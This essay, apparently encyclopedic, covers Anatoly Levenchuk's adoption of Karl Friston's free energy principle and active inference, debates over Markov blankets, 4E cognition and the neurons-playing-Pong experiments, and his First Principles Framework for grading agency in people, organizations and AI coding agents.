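# Anatoly Levenchuk on active inference, Karl Friston and theories of intelligence

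## Levenchuk's work and the ideas he takes from Friston and cognitive science

Anatoly Levenchuk is a Russian systems engineer, consultant and teacher who blogs as ailev. During the 2020s he has developed a general account of intelligence and agency that he applies to people, organizations and machines. Much of its theory comes from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Friston's free energy principle is the claim that any system that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimizing variational free energy, a quantity that roughly measures how badly the system's expectations fit what happens to it. Levenchuk also draws on 4E cognition, the view that thinking involves the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. He turned these ideas into teaching material for engineers and managers, and later into a way of describing how far a system acts as an agent.

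### A consultant's route to Friston

Levenchuk began consulting in the late 1980s, according to *About Us*, a page from TechInvestLab, where he was a partner. Ontolog Forum's profile, *Anatoly Levenchuk*, reads like a CV he wrote himself. It lists work on early Russian share offerings, the reorganization of a regional power company, the architecture of a Russian e-government project (2003–2005) and a reform of systems engineering in the nuclear industry (2008–2011). He also founded the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering.

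Much of this work depended on ontologies. In engineering, an ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of thing that matter in a field and the relations between them, so that a pump in the designer's database can be recognized as the same pump in the maintenance crew's. In 2011 Levenchuk was principal consultant on an equipment catalog of this kind for the shipbuilding industry. In *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking*, Levenchuk (2023) says such formal work peaked in 2008–2013 and concedes that public interest then faded. He looks to physics for a new foundation.

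By then he was mainly a teacher. *Левенчук Анатолий*, his speaker page for the SQA Days software conferences, lists him as scientific head of the School of Systems Management, which also teaches under the name Aisystant. In his 2023 SQA Days talk, he presented the "intellect stack", an ordered set of general thinking practices for strengthening intelligence. Since 2025 he has also published the First Principles Framework (FPF), a specification of reasoning patterns for engineering, research and mixed teams of people and AI.

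Levenchuk was using Friston's ideas in his published writing by late 2022, and he may well have read him earlier. The abstracts of Levenchuk's 2020 talks present systems thinking as a way to manage collective attention in complex projects and do not mention Friston. Two years later, he had a theory to support this concern with attention. His blog essay *Towards a Third-Generation Systems Ontology*, posted under the name ailev, describes an ontology as a guide to the objects worth distinguishing "for reliable active/embodied inference" and cites a chapter by Friston on embodied inference. The blog's stored copy has no date, but a copy on another site has 5 November 2022 in its file name. The 2023 paper is a revised version of this essay.

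People at Levenchuk's school have worked on active inference, the account of agents built on Friston's principle. The preprint *Active Inference & Behavior Engineering for Teams* (2020), with Alex Vyatkin as first author, proposed tools for remote teams that combine it with systems engineering. The Active Inference Institute (2024), a nonprofit that promotes the field, traces its history to the meeting of co-founders that led to this preprint. The transcript by Friston, Douglass and colleagues (2021), *1st Applied Active Inference Symposium*, lists the Moscow school as an affiliation for Vyatkin and another participant, Ivan Metelkin. Levenchuk is not listed as a participant in the symposium or as a co-author on the Institute's 2024 survey. The survey includes "techno-evolution", a favorite word of his, among the Institute's values, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a personal role,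 and the documented link is through his school.

### Generative models, surprise and the Markov blanket

Friston became known for his statistical methods for analyzing brain scans, and the central concept of his theory comes from that work. A scanner records a signal caused by unseen brain activity, so the analyst needs a model of how that activity produces the signal. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), an editorial written in Friston's honor, traces this idea from data analysis to a theory of the brain. According to this theory, the brain is in the same position as the analyst because it has only sensory signals and must infer their causes.

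A *generative model* is a system's probabilistic model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it senses. It combines the probability of each hidden state *s* before any evidence arrives, written p(s), with the probability of each observation *o* given that state, written p(o|s). *Surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, −ln p(o), and does not require a feeling of astonishment. It is zero for an observation of probability 1 and increases as the probability falls.

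Describing a system's model and its observations requires a boundary between the system and everything else. This boundary is the *Markov blanket*, the set of states through which the system's inside and outside influence each other. Its sensory states carry influence inward, and its active states carry it outward. For example, the crew of a submerged submarine learn about the sea from sonar and gauges, and they affect it through the propeller and rudder. If we know the state of all those instruments and controls, knowing what the crew are thinking gives us no further information about the sea. A Markov blanket is formally defined by this conditional independence, so it need not be a membrane or a hull, and its location depends on which variables the modeler has chosen.

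Variational free energy joins the model to the system's current beliefs:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is what the system believes about the hidden state, as a set of probabilities, and p(s|o) is what it should believe after the observation, according to Bayes' rule. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the two. It is the average over all states of the logarithm of q(s) divided by p(s|o), weighted by q(s). The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The last term is surprise. Free energy is therefore surprise plus this gap, so it can never be less than surprise.

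### A machine with an alarm

At the 2021 symposium, Friston recommended toy models as the best way to give newcomers a feel for the approach. Suppose a technician looks after a machine that is faulty with probability 0.1. Its alarm goes off with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is not.

The alarm had an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, so the surprise when it sounds is −ln 0.27 = 1.31 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault is now 0.09/0.27, or one third. A technician who ignores the alarm and keeps the belief at 0.1 has a free energy of 1.46 nats, which is the surprise of 1.31 plus a gap of 0.15. Raising the belief to one third closes the gap and reduces the free energy to 1.31 nats.

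The formula as it stands looks circular, since it requires the correct answer p(s|o) in order to measure the distance from it. With two hidden states that hardly matters. With millions, nobody can compute the correct answer directly. But simple algebra gives the same quantity in another form:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

where E stands for the average under the beliefs q(s). Everything here comes either from the generative model or from the current beliefs. The KL term is now the distance the technician's beliefs have moved from where they started, and the remainder measures how poorly those beliefs account for the alarm. For the stubborn technician the sum is 0 + 1.46. For the one who updates it is 0.20 + 1.11 = 1.31. Changing one's mind costs something, and here the better explanation more than pays for it. This is why free energy is useful as a stand-in for surprise: a system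 can lower it step by step without ever knowing the exact answer.

Levenchuk writes in his paper that systems of every size reduce the "Bayesian" surprise of a mismatch between expected and actual measurements. Statisticians often use "Bayesian surprise" for how far an observation moves beliefs, which is 0.20 nats in this example. The mismatch Levenchuk describes is closer to plain surprise, which is 1.31 nats in the example.

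### Acting, and choosing what to do

The technician can't lower free energy below 1.31 nats by thinking further, because the alarm has already sounded, but can still act to change what happens next. In active inference, both perception and action lower free energy, perception by changing beliefs and action by changing the world. Parr and colleagues describe even bodily movement this way. They treat a motor command as a prediction about how the limb will feel, which the movement then makes true.

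When the chance of a fault is one third, the alarm's next reading is close to a coin toss, with an expected surprise of 0.68 nats. If a perfect inspection first shows whether the machine is faulty, the expected surprise drops to 0.44 nats on average. But a machine known to be broken is more predictable than one known to be working (0.33 nats against 0.50), because it sounds its alarm nine times in ten. A technician who cared only about avoiding surprise could therefore be content with a broken machine.

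Active inference avoids this by writing preferences into the model as expectations. Suppose the technician expects the readings of a healthy machine, which are silence with probability 0.8 and an alarm with probability 0.2. Measured against those expectations, the next reading has an expected surprise of 0.82 nats if nobody touches the machine and 0.50 nats if somebody repairs it, so the technician now has a reason to repair it.

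Ordinary free energy cannot rank such plans, because it depends on an observation that the agent does not yet have. In the theory, the agent therefore compares plans by their *expected free energy*, which is the expected surprise of a plan's outcomes, measured against the preferred ones, minus the information the plan should yield. Lower is better, so a plan ranks higher if it should yield more information or better reach the preferred outcomes. The technician example assumes that inspection and repair cost nothing and always work, that a fault stays until someone mends it, and that the technician has no preference between the possible inspection results.

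| Plan | Expected surprise against preferences | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next reading | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Repair at once | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inspect, then repair if faulty | 0.50 | 0.64 | −0.14 |

Inspecting first wins. The machine ends up sound and equally likely to be silent whether the technician inspects it first or repairs it immediately, so inspection is better only because it reveals whether the machine was faulty. A conventional decision-maker, who values information only for what it helps to achieve, would be indifferent between the two unless repairs cost money. Here, curiosity is part of the objective. That can be seen as a strength, since animals and people do explore, or as an assumption that needs defending. If the technician rated the trouble of inspecting at more than 0.64 nats, immediate repair would win.

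According to Friston, this forward-looking step sets active inference apart. He told the symposium that a statistician who minimizes variational free energy over data already in hand is playing "only half the game". Active inference also differs from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, because its single objective has to cover both forming beliefs and pursuing goals.

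### A general description and particular models

The free energy principle and active inference are easily confused. Friston calls the principle a version of the principle of least action, the rule from physics that identifies the path a system will take. It describes the most likely paths of anything that a Markov blanket can separate from its surroundings. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* defends it as "a tautology like Noether's theorem", a mathematical result that holds wherever its premises do. The commenter accepts that even a rock then "learns", since its temperature amounts to an inference about the temperature outside, but insists that active inference is different. The Alignment Forum's entry *Free energy principle* likewise calls active inference a process theory, one that describes how agents actually work.

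The technician example shows the difference. To produce the table above, somebody had to specify the hidden states, the alarm's reliability, the available plans and the preferences. The resulting model of one agent predicts that this technician will inspect before repairing. If real technicians repair without inspecting, the model is wrong, and its author must change the preferences or add some costs. The free energy principle is unaffected, because it never predicted anything about technicians. Friston and colleagues record him making a related point, that once the generative model is right "usually everything else follows suit". Nearly all of the work is therefore in getting the generative model right, and the principle does not supply that model.

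Not everyone keeps to this division. The Active Inference Institute uses "active inference" to describe all systems "from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems", whereas Friston uses the principle for that. The blog essay by ailev applies the phrase "active/embodied inference" to anything that lowers its free energy, however little intelligence it has. The school's course material, in Aisystant's *Second and third generation of the systemic approach*, credits Friston's group with a new turn in systems thinking through its work on active perception. Merging the two ideas is convenient for a teacher who wants to describe molecules and companies in the same terms. But it also makes it easy to assume that the principle's generality supports a particular model of a company, when the evidence for that model has to come from how the company behaves.

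### The four Es

Levenchuk habitually writes "active/embodied inference" as a single phrase. The word "embodied" comes from a movement that arose separately from Friston's mathematics. Its strands developed from the 1980s onward in opposition to the idea that thinking happens entirely inside the head. The movement's label, 4E, dates from academic meetings in 2006 and 2007.

Cognition is *embodied* when it uses parts of the body other than the brain, as when a child adds seven and five on her fingers. It is *embedded* when it relies on its surroundings, as when a cook lays out ingredients in order of use so that she has less to remember. It is *enacted* when it consists partly of skilled action. For example, a shopper turns and squeezes an avocado to find out whether it is ripe, and the squeezing is part of perceiving the ripeness. It is *extended* when something outside the body becomes part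 of the thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the standard example in 1998, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without question. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people.

The last E, extended cognition, is the most disputed. Critics reply that the notebook only helps the man remember, as a lamp helps someone read without being part of the reading. If they are right, extended cognition is no different from embedded cognition.

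Friston told the symposium that active inference reflects this movement because it treats sensing as something an agent does. But his mathematics does not obviously settle the dispute over the notebook. One can try to draw the Markov blanket around the man alone or around the man and his notebook, and philosophers disagree about whether the formalism can determine which is the boundary of a mind. Levenchuk leans toward the wider boundary in his essay, where he follows the physicist David Deutsch in counting both human brains and groups of people together with their machines as computers.

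## One account of systems from molecules to societies

Levenchuk makes his fullest case for describing brains, companies and machines in the same terms in *Systems Thinking*, a course at his school that was called *Practical Systems Thinking* for a couple of years. The evidence that he wrote it is indirect but consistent. In the introduction published by Aisystant, the author thanks readers of his blog, ailev, which is also listed in Levenchuk's SQA Days profile. Ontolog Forum lists Levenchuk as the author of several textbooks on systems thinking. He writes that the course would hardly exist in its present form without the help of colleagues and students. The first version dates from 2014, and he added the material on systems of every size in the seventh edition, in 2022.

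### From keeping a form to being an agent

The argument, in Aisystant's *Scale-free descriptions of physical systems*, starts from an analogy. Large molecules combined into cells, and cells into multicellular organisms. Engineers combined transistors into chips, chips into computers, and computers into data centers and networks. To get beyond the resemblance, Levenchuk wants a *scale-free description*, one that applies in the same form to systems of any size. His reasoning runs as follows:

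1. Some objects, such as molecules and people, keep their form over time, and a general theory should explain why.
2. Such an object can be described as minimizing free energy, in the informational sense, and so as having expectations.
3. The description holds from elementary particles through molecules and cells to people and societies. It also holds over any stretch of time, whether a system's construction, its working life or the evolution of its kind.
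4. Every interaction can be read both as measuring the world and as changing it. Even a molecule is therefore a "proto-agent" that in some way perceives and alters its surroundings.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which stability alone does not justify. A diamond lasts because the bonds between its carbon atoms are strong, and saying that it "expects" to remain a diamond adds nothing to that explanation. The same language may add something when applied to a person, because people form expectations and act on them.

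### Minimal physicalism and constructor theory

Levenchuk bases much of this on "minimal physicalism", which he credits to Fields, Glazebrook, Levin and Friston. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin set it out in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness* (2021). Friston was not a co-author, but they borrow his view of the cell membrane as a Markov blanket. They assume quantum information theory, that the world under study is finite, and that its two parts, A and B, are not entangled, so each has a state of its own.

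Any interaction between A and B then amounts to an exchange of answers to yes/no questions. It works as if a row of coins lay between them. A sets the coins and B reads them, then B sets them and A reads them. Setting the coins is acting, reading them is measuring, and recording each answer takes at least a certain amount of energy. Since A can learn about B only from the coins, the row of coins is a Markov blanket. This description doesn't depend on size, so the authors apply it to molecules, cells, social groups and ecosystems.

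This supports Levenchuk's fourth step more than his second, because exchanging bits does not make either party a system with expectations worth studying. Fields and colleagues also need the *reference frame*, a built-in standard against which a system compares what it detects. In the bacterium *E. coli*, one standard is the default ratio of two forms of a signaling protein. Whether the current ratio is above or below the default determines whether the bacterium swims straight or tumbles. *E. coli* apparently has no reference frame for three-dimensional space, so the authors predict that it doesn't experience the space it swims through.

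They therefore require an explicit account of how a system detects each property it responds to. A manager who says that a company "senses" falling demand would have to name the reports, people and thresholds that do the sensing. Levenchuk calls the framework a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is present everywhere in nature. Fields and colleagues state a narrower hypothesis, that consciousness and cognition characterize all living systems.

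Levenchuk also draws on David Deutsch's constructor theory, which restates the laws of physics as rules about which transformations are possible. A *constructor* is anything that can bring about a transformation and keep the ability to do it again. Levenchuk's examples are a catalyst, a robot with a universal computer and a living being. The theory suits engineers because it deals with what can be made. Unlike active inference, it contains no generative model and no surprise, so it can describe how a catalyst changes its surroundings while staying the same, without attributing expectations to it. The two are separate theories that both apply at every scale, and Levenchuk connects them by analogy.

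### Neurons that played Pong

Levenchuk cites as evidence a "hybrot", a hybrid of living neurons and a machine, that learned to play the arcade game Pong. He calls it one of the strongest confirmations of this line of work. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen et al., 2022), which Friston co-authored, describes brain cells grown on electrode-covered chips and connected to a simplified version of the game, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location indicated the ball's height and whose rate indicated its distance. Firing in one part of the chip moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down.

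The feedback tested an idea from active inference. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same short burst. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The team reasoned that if the cells act to lower their free energy, they should come to avoid misses, because misses bring unpredictable stimulation.

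The team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions. In 239 of them, mouse or human cell cultures played with full information. The controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures with full information lengthened their rallies, and in the later period their rallies were longer than those of every control group. The human cultures started out worse than the empty chips. More paddle movement doesn't explain the gain, since the noise-driven paddle moved most and played no better than the other controls. The standard of play was still low, as the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long.

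A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual bursts and noise, some received silence after a miss, and for others the ball bounced and play continued. Only the first group improved significantly over time, so information about the ball's position was not enough for learning. The cultures given silence still ended ahead of those given no feedback.

The evidence for a link to free energy is weaker than the evidence for learning. The team used the disorder of the cells' firing as a rough proxy for surprise. As predicted, disorder was lower during play than at rest and rose after the noise, but it rose even higher after silence, which is a predictable stimulus. Kagan and colleagues reply that the ball's random restart still made a miss unpredictable. That is reasonable, though it makes the prediction harder to disprove. They also suggest that regular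 bursts may stabilize the connections between neurons while noise unsettles them, which could explain the learning without invoking beliefs. They call their results "not conclusive" and report that the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each new session.

The published disagreement was mostly about words. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) disputed the claim of "intelligent and sentient behavior" in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with thirty signatories. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had already told the Science Media Centre (2022) that these were "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a deliberately modest technical sense. The original paper defines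 it as being "responsive to sensory impressions", which makes the claim easier to accept but much less interesting.

Later work suggests that Pong is a weak test of cognition. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) replaced the neurons with a water-filled polymer gel, and its play also improved. Ions in the gel gather quickly under an electric field and disperse slowly, so earlier stimulation leaves a trace that affects later responses. The team's university, the University of Reading, suggested in a news release, *Hydrogel brain learns to play pong* (2024), that the principles of learning might be more universal than scientists had thought. Supporters of scale-free descriptions can welcome that, but if a gel can improve at Pong, we learn little from such improvement about what neurons have that gels lack. Also, the ions minimize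 physical free energy, which Levenchuk himself distinguishes from the informational kind.

Strong and colleagues describe a more demanding test by Takuya Isomura's group, which trained neurons on a mixture of two signals and predicted from free energy minimization how the network would reorganize. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* (2025), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues simulated the Pong cultures with processes that minimize free energy. They now distinguished reactive behavior from sentient behavior, in which an agent models the consequences of its actions, and from intentional behavior, which aims at a goal. The simulation shows that such processes could produce the play, but not whether the neurons work that way.

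The Pong result is good evidence that small networks of neurons can change their activity within minutes when their actions have consequences. Levenchuk also needs evidence about companies, and the result provides very little. Kagan's team defined in advance what counted as sensing, acting, a hit and a miss, and an explanation based on synapses would not apply to a firm. A comparable test might give some departments consistent feedback after poor decisions and others scrambled feedback. The investigators would have to state beforehand what each department expects, then check whether surprise predicts its behavior better than pay, orders or fear of dismissal.

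### The thermostat and the bacterium

Even if the theory fit a system's behavior perfectly, we would still have to ask what it explains. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, raises this question in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He accepts that the human cortex predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors, a claim that could have turned out false, but he objects to the principle as a theory of everything an organism does. He argues that the principle is a tautology, so anything people can derive from it they can also derive directly from its premises. He says he has never seen a concrete claim about the brain that was easier to understand in terms of free energy.

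Byrnes's best example is a thermostat. In active inference terms, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater. Suppose one is set to 18 degrees and the other to 21. If the heater needs a signal from both, the room settles near 18, and if either signal is enough, it settles near 21. An engineer can tell which will happen from the wiring, but not from what each thermostat "expects", which is the same in both cases. Companies have many similar arrangements. Whether a purchase needs one manager's approval or two, for example, can matter more than what either manager expects.

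Byrnes also objects that a theory which fits bacteria and people equally well is an odd starting point for explaining human curiosity or self-reflection, which have no close equivalent in bacteria. He complains that writers in this field use "prediction" for what both a thermostat and a weather computer do, although only the computer produces a signal meant to match a future one. A later addition to the post points out that people can expect something without wanting it, and the reverse. The mathematics can partly answer this objection, since expected free energy compares the outcomes an agent foresees with the ones it prefers, and the confusion comes from calling both of them expectations.

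Roman Leventov, who also writes about AI safety, answered in March 2023 in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He argues that the principle is meant to be general. It supplies a common vocabulary for goals, beliefs and agents, which he considers especially useful for AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. He thinks control theory works well for devices that engineers design and much less well for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Active inference also contains standard reinforcement learning as a special case. As evidence that the theory is useful in practice, he cites the Pong experiment, which he finds hard to explain without it. This is his weakest point, because Kagan's team itself offered an explanation in terms of synapses.

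A shared vocabulary may be all Levenchuk's students need. He wants them to keep track of parts, products, teams and markets in a single line of reasoning, and common terms can help with that even if they explain none of these things. His second step is more ambitious because he wants to explain why stable things are stable.

Leventov's concessions matter more here than his defense. He doubts that the free energy principle is a theory of agency, since it concerns beliefs about the present, while agents also act on beliefs about the future. He says the literature "papers over" this gap, and he prefers to treat active inference as a separate theory inspired by the principle. He also calls active inference, in its current form, "already doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine its beliefs into one coherent set of probabilities, and he thinks most cognitive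 systems can't. For example, people may answer two survey questions differently depending on which comes first, so that no fixed set of probabilities for the answers fits both orders.

He compares the theory to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful even though it is wrong as a fundamental account. Levenchuk allows for the problem by including an "extended" kind of Bayesian surprise, but Leventov wrote in 2023 that a quantum version of active inference did not yet exist. If the worry is sound, it should apply especially to organizations, whose departments often hold beliefs that nobody has reconciled.

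In *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023), Friston and his co-authors grant part of Byrnes's case. They say that the principle, which covers even stones, cannot distinguish the living from the nonliving or the conscious from the nonconscious. If so, we cannot conclude that a company is an agent just because it minimizes free energy.

### Boundaries in the world and boundaries in the model

Every version of the argument depends on a Markov blanket around the system, and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a blanket is. The dispute became prominent with *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a 2021 paper by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues. Markov blankets began as a statistical tool for simplifying models, but Friston and his followers also use the term for real boundaries, such as the edge of a cell. Bruineberg's group argued that the mathematics of the first use does not justify the second.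 In the commentary *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, Gomez-Marin wrote that "Life can't live in a map" and agreed that mathematical models can turn into "mindless metaphysics."

The receptors and channels in a cell's membrane carry most of the traffic between inside and outside, so the cell's physical boundary is nearly a Markov blanket. A company's sales and purchasing staff do not form one, because the company's inside and outside remain correlated even when we know everything that passes through those departments. The engineers read the same news as the customers, for example, and some of them have friends at a rival firm. An analyst can add news and friendships to the boundary until inside and outside are independent given the boundary, but each addition makes the result look less like the company on the organization chart.

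Minimal physicalism doesn't help defend the idea that the boundary is real. Fields and colleagues point out that A's environment can be divided in any way without changing A's interaction with it, and they conclude that the objects A finds there exist as objects only relative to A. Levenchuk can therefore define a blanket at every scale, but he can't use the theory to determine which blankets mark the systems that matter.

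### Enactivists against internal models

Enactivism, the source of the "enacted" in 4E, raises a more basic difficulty for "active/embodied inference", because Friston's theory begins with the kind of internal model that enactivists want to do without. Its supporters hold that a living thing has a point of view because it must keep producing itself. Its processes depend on one another, and if they stop, it dies. On this view, that is why food matters to a bacterium, which needs no stored model that gives food a high value. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, explain why enactivists distrust such models. A system that worked only from an internal model would have to determine which of the many things it knows are relevant now, and AI researchers have struggled to build systems that can do this.

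Some enactivists reject the combination outright. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path*, say that the claims of compatibility rest on misreadings of enactive concepts. Critics argue that steady states are the wrong picture of life, because a caterpillar survives by becoming something very different, and a system forgets its history once it returns to a steady state. They also argue that the mathematics fits only systems that influence their surroundings in the same way as their surroundings influence them, whereas an organism actively regulates the exchange. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, likewise criticizes the reduction of biological existence to the stability of a few essential variables. These objections bear directly on Levenchuk's first step, which treats persistence as keeping one's form. Nokia, for example, persisted while changing from a pulp mill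 into a company that sold telephones.

Leventov points out that a late-2022 version of Friston's free energy principle describes whole paths through time and does not require a steady state, so older criticisms may not apply to it. Kiverstein and colleagues look for a compromise. They accept that one can model a pair of swinging pendulums as inferring each other's states, but add that "this is only a description". They distinguish this from adaptive active inference, in which a system selects actions by their expected free energy, as a simulated bacterium does when it learns to swim toward food. They think such adaptive systems could meet the enactivists' demands, though they know of nobody who has built the formal models that would show it.

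*Living models or life modelled?* (van Es, 2020) offers the simplest way to reconcile Friston with 4E cognition. It treats the models as tools that scientists use to understand organisms, which need not contain models themselves. An enactivist can accept the free energy principle on those terms. Levenchuk could too, but he would have to give up the claim that a molecule or a company has expectations of its own. A company's generative model would then be a description written by, say, a consultant, and its value would depend on how well it predicted.

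## Measuring agency in people, organizations and machines

If calling a company an agent is only a way of describing it, someone has to decide when the description is justified and how much it implies. Levenchuk's rules for this are in the First Principles Framework (FPF), a collection of *patterns*. According to FPF's *Preface (non-normative)*, a pattern is a kind of contract that sets out a problem and a solution and ends with a checklist.

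Levenchuk wrote the framework with the help of AI. The September 2025 edition, *First Principles Framework* (2025), lists him and an "assortment of LLMs" (large language models) as authors. In the July 2026 readme, *First Principles Framework (FPF)* (2026), he acknowledges "AI-agent assistance" and describes the work as an "eternal alpha", already in use on real projects but still changing. He also says it is probably too heavy for small tasks where feedback is quick and easy to get.

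### An agent is a system in a role

FPF's pattern A.13, *The Agential Role & Agency Spectrum*, which Levenchuk last revised on 31 May 2026, treats agency as "a way some systems operate" rather than a kind of thing. It defines an agent as a system that plays an agential role, which is a license to pursue goals, in a stated context. For example, a surgeon is an agent in the operating room but a passive load in the elevator that takes her there.

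FPF separates systems, which are physical and do things, from *epistemes*, which are items of knowledge such as theories and standards. Under FPF's *Holonic Foundation*, only systems can hold roles that involve acting, and an episteme changes only when an outside system changes it. A document therefore cannot be an agent. Levenchuk's example is the PDF of ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, which a team can use to justify its actions but which can't do anything itself. The rule helps in an inquiry because a statement like "the specification decided to update the system" leaves out whoever made the update.

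Levenchuk also criticizes companies that call their products agents because the word sells. Under A.13, anyone who calls a system an agent has to name the system, the role and the context, and has to give evidence for any description of how autonomous it is.

### Five characteristics and five grades

The evidence is an *agency profile*, which describes one agent in one context by five characteristics. Levenchuk cites active inference as a basis for the profile, but some of the characteristics match the theory more closely than others.

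| Characteristic | What it measures | Nearest part of active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary maintenance capacity | How well the system keeps its structure and functions intact under disturbance | The persistence of a system behind its Markov blanket |
| Predictive horizon | How far ahead the agent's model reaches, in time or in chains of cause and effect | The generative model's forecasts of what each plan would lead to |
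| Model plasticity | How fast the agent revises its model after prediction errors | Learning, in which the generative model itself changes |
| Policy enactment reliability | How likely the agent is to carry out the method it has chosen | Only the word "policy", the theory's term for a plan |
| Objective complexity | How elaborate the agent's goals are, from one set-point to abstract aims | Preferences, though the theory does not rank them by complexity |

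Plasticity is easy to confuse with ordinary changes of mind. When the technician hears an alarm and suspects a fault, they change a belief about one machine. They would show plasticity if, after a run of false alarms, they stopped assuming that a healthy machine sounds its alarm only one time in five.

The profile also omits the value that agents in active inference place on information for its own sake. That value is why the technician inspected the machine before repairing it, but a technician who always repaired at once could have the same five scores. Levenchuk presents A.13 as a distillation of an "emerging scientific consensus", which overstates the agreement, since many of the theory's premises are in dispute.

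For teaching and quick communication, he condenses the profile into a grade.

| Grade | Typical profile | Levenchuk's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-agential | No boundary maintenance, prediction or learning | A rock, a document |
| 1, reactive | Boundary maintenance only | A thermostat |
| 2, predictive | Boundary maintenance and prediction, with a fixed model | Predictive cruise control; a chess engine that plans but learns no new strategies |
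| 3, adaptive | Boundary maintenance, prediction and learning | A sensor array that recalibrates itself |
| 4, reflective or strategic | High scores on all five, with reasoning about its own reasoning | An autonomous research system; a self-organizing DevOps team, which builds and runs software |

The examples don't always fit the criteria for their grades. Grade 4 calls for high reliability, for instance, but Levenchuk gives his DevOps team a 4 while rating its reliability "Medium-High". A system's role and grade can also conflict. Under A.13, any system in a "transformer" role, meaning one that is modifying something else, is an agent. If an engineer assigned that role to a catalyst, the catalyst would be an agent by definition even though its grade is non-agential.

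### A model file, a coding agent and a team

The following illustration uses invented figures to compare a language model stored as a file, the same model running as a coding agent, and a team of four people and three such agents that maintains a payment service.

| | Model file | Coding agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it hold the role? | No | Yes, in one code repository | Yes, for the payment service |
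| Boundary maintenance | None | Low: it can repair its workspace but not restart itself | High: it replaces members who leave |
| Predictive horizon | None | The next 30 steps of a repair | The next two releases |
| Model plasticity | None | It keeps notes, but its weights stay fixed | It changes its methods after failures |
| Reliability | None | Carries out 41 of 50 plans | Carries out 9 of 12 plans |
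| Objectives | None | Fix a bug without breaking the tests | Balance speed, cost and security |
| Grade | 0 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

The file contains nearly all of the coding agent's knowledge, but it still gets a 0 because the role belongs to the whole running system, which consists of the model, a server, tools and a program that feeds results back to the model. This is the most practical part of the scheme, because whether "the model" is an agent depends mostly on the rest of the system, including which tools the model can use.

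The agent's grade is adaptive if its notes count as part of its model, and predictive if only its weights do. A.13 doesn't settle this. The reliability figures (82% for the agent and 75% for the team) also don't show that the agent is better, because its plan to fix a bug is easier to carry out than the team's plan to release a payment service.

### When a group becomes an agent

Under A.13, a team or swarm can be an agent only if somebody first models it as a system with a defined boundary and a method of coordination, so a list of people is not an agent. The coordination method corresponds to the wiring between Byrnes's two thermostats. That wiring determined the room's temperature regardless of what each thermostat "expected".

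The example in FPF's *Supervisor–Subholon Feedback Loop* is a swarm of delivery drones that communicate over a wireless network. An algorithm running across all the drones supervises them. Its generative model is a shared map of the area and of every drone's current state, and its objective is to maximize deliveries for the whole fleet. (Strictly, the supervisor has to be the drones that run the algorithm, since FPF doesn't let a method hold a role.)

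Sometimes coordination produces a new whole, and the modeler then has to declare a *meta-holon transition*. A holon is anything we can treat both as a whole and as a part. A.13 makes the declaration compulsory when a collection of systems develops a new supervisory structure and its agency profile crosses a documented threshold. FPF's *Meta-Holon Transition (MHT)* gives a longer list of possible grounds:

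- a new boundary, objective or supervisory loop
- more capability than the weakest part should allow
- the crossing of an agency threshold
- a settled new phase, such as the move from testing to service
- a move into a context with different terms, units or rules

One of these can be enough, but only if the modeler rules out better parts, better-matched interfaces and a corrected order of steps as explanations for the improvement. In Levenchuk's example, the slowest actuator limits an industrial plant's performance. Engineers then connect the plant's sensor and actuator in a feedback loop, and performance rises without any upgraded parts. The regulated plant therefore counts as a new whole with its own objective.

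Suppose the four people in the payment team each start using a coding agent privately. They work faster, but only the parts of the team have improved. Suppose they then set up a shared process that assigns tasks to people and agents, monitors the error rate and can stop a release. This process adds a new objective and a new supervisory loop, so the team should declare a new agent. They would have to record who made the change, where the new boundary lies and why a simpler explanation is inadequate. The old evidence would still apply to the old arrangement, but the new agent would need its own evidence.

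### Why the members may not predict the group

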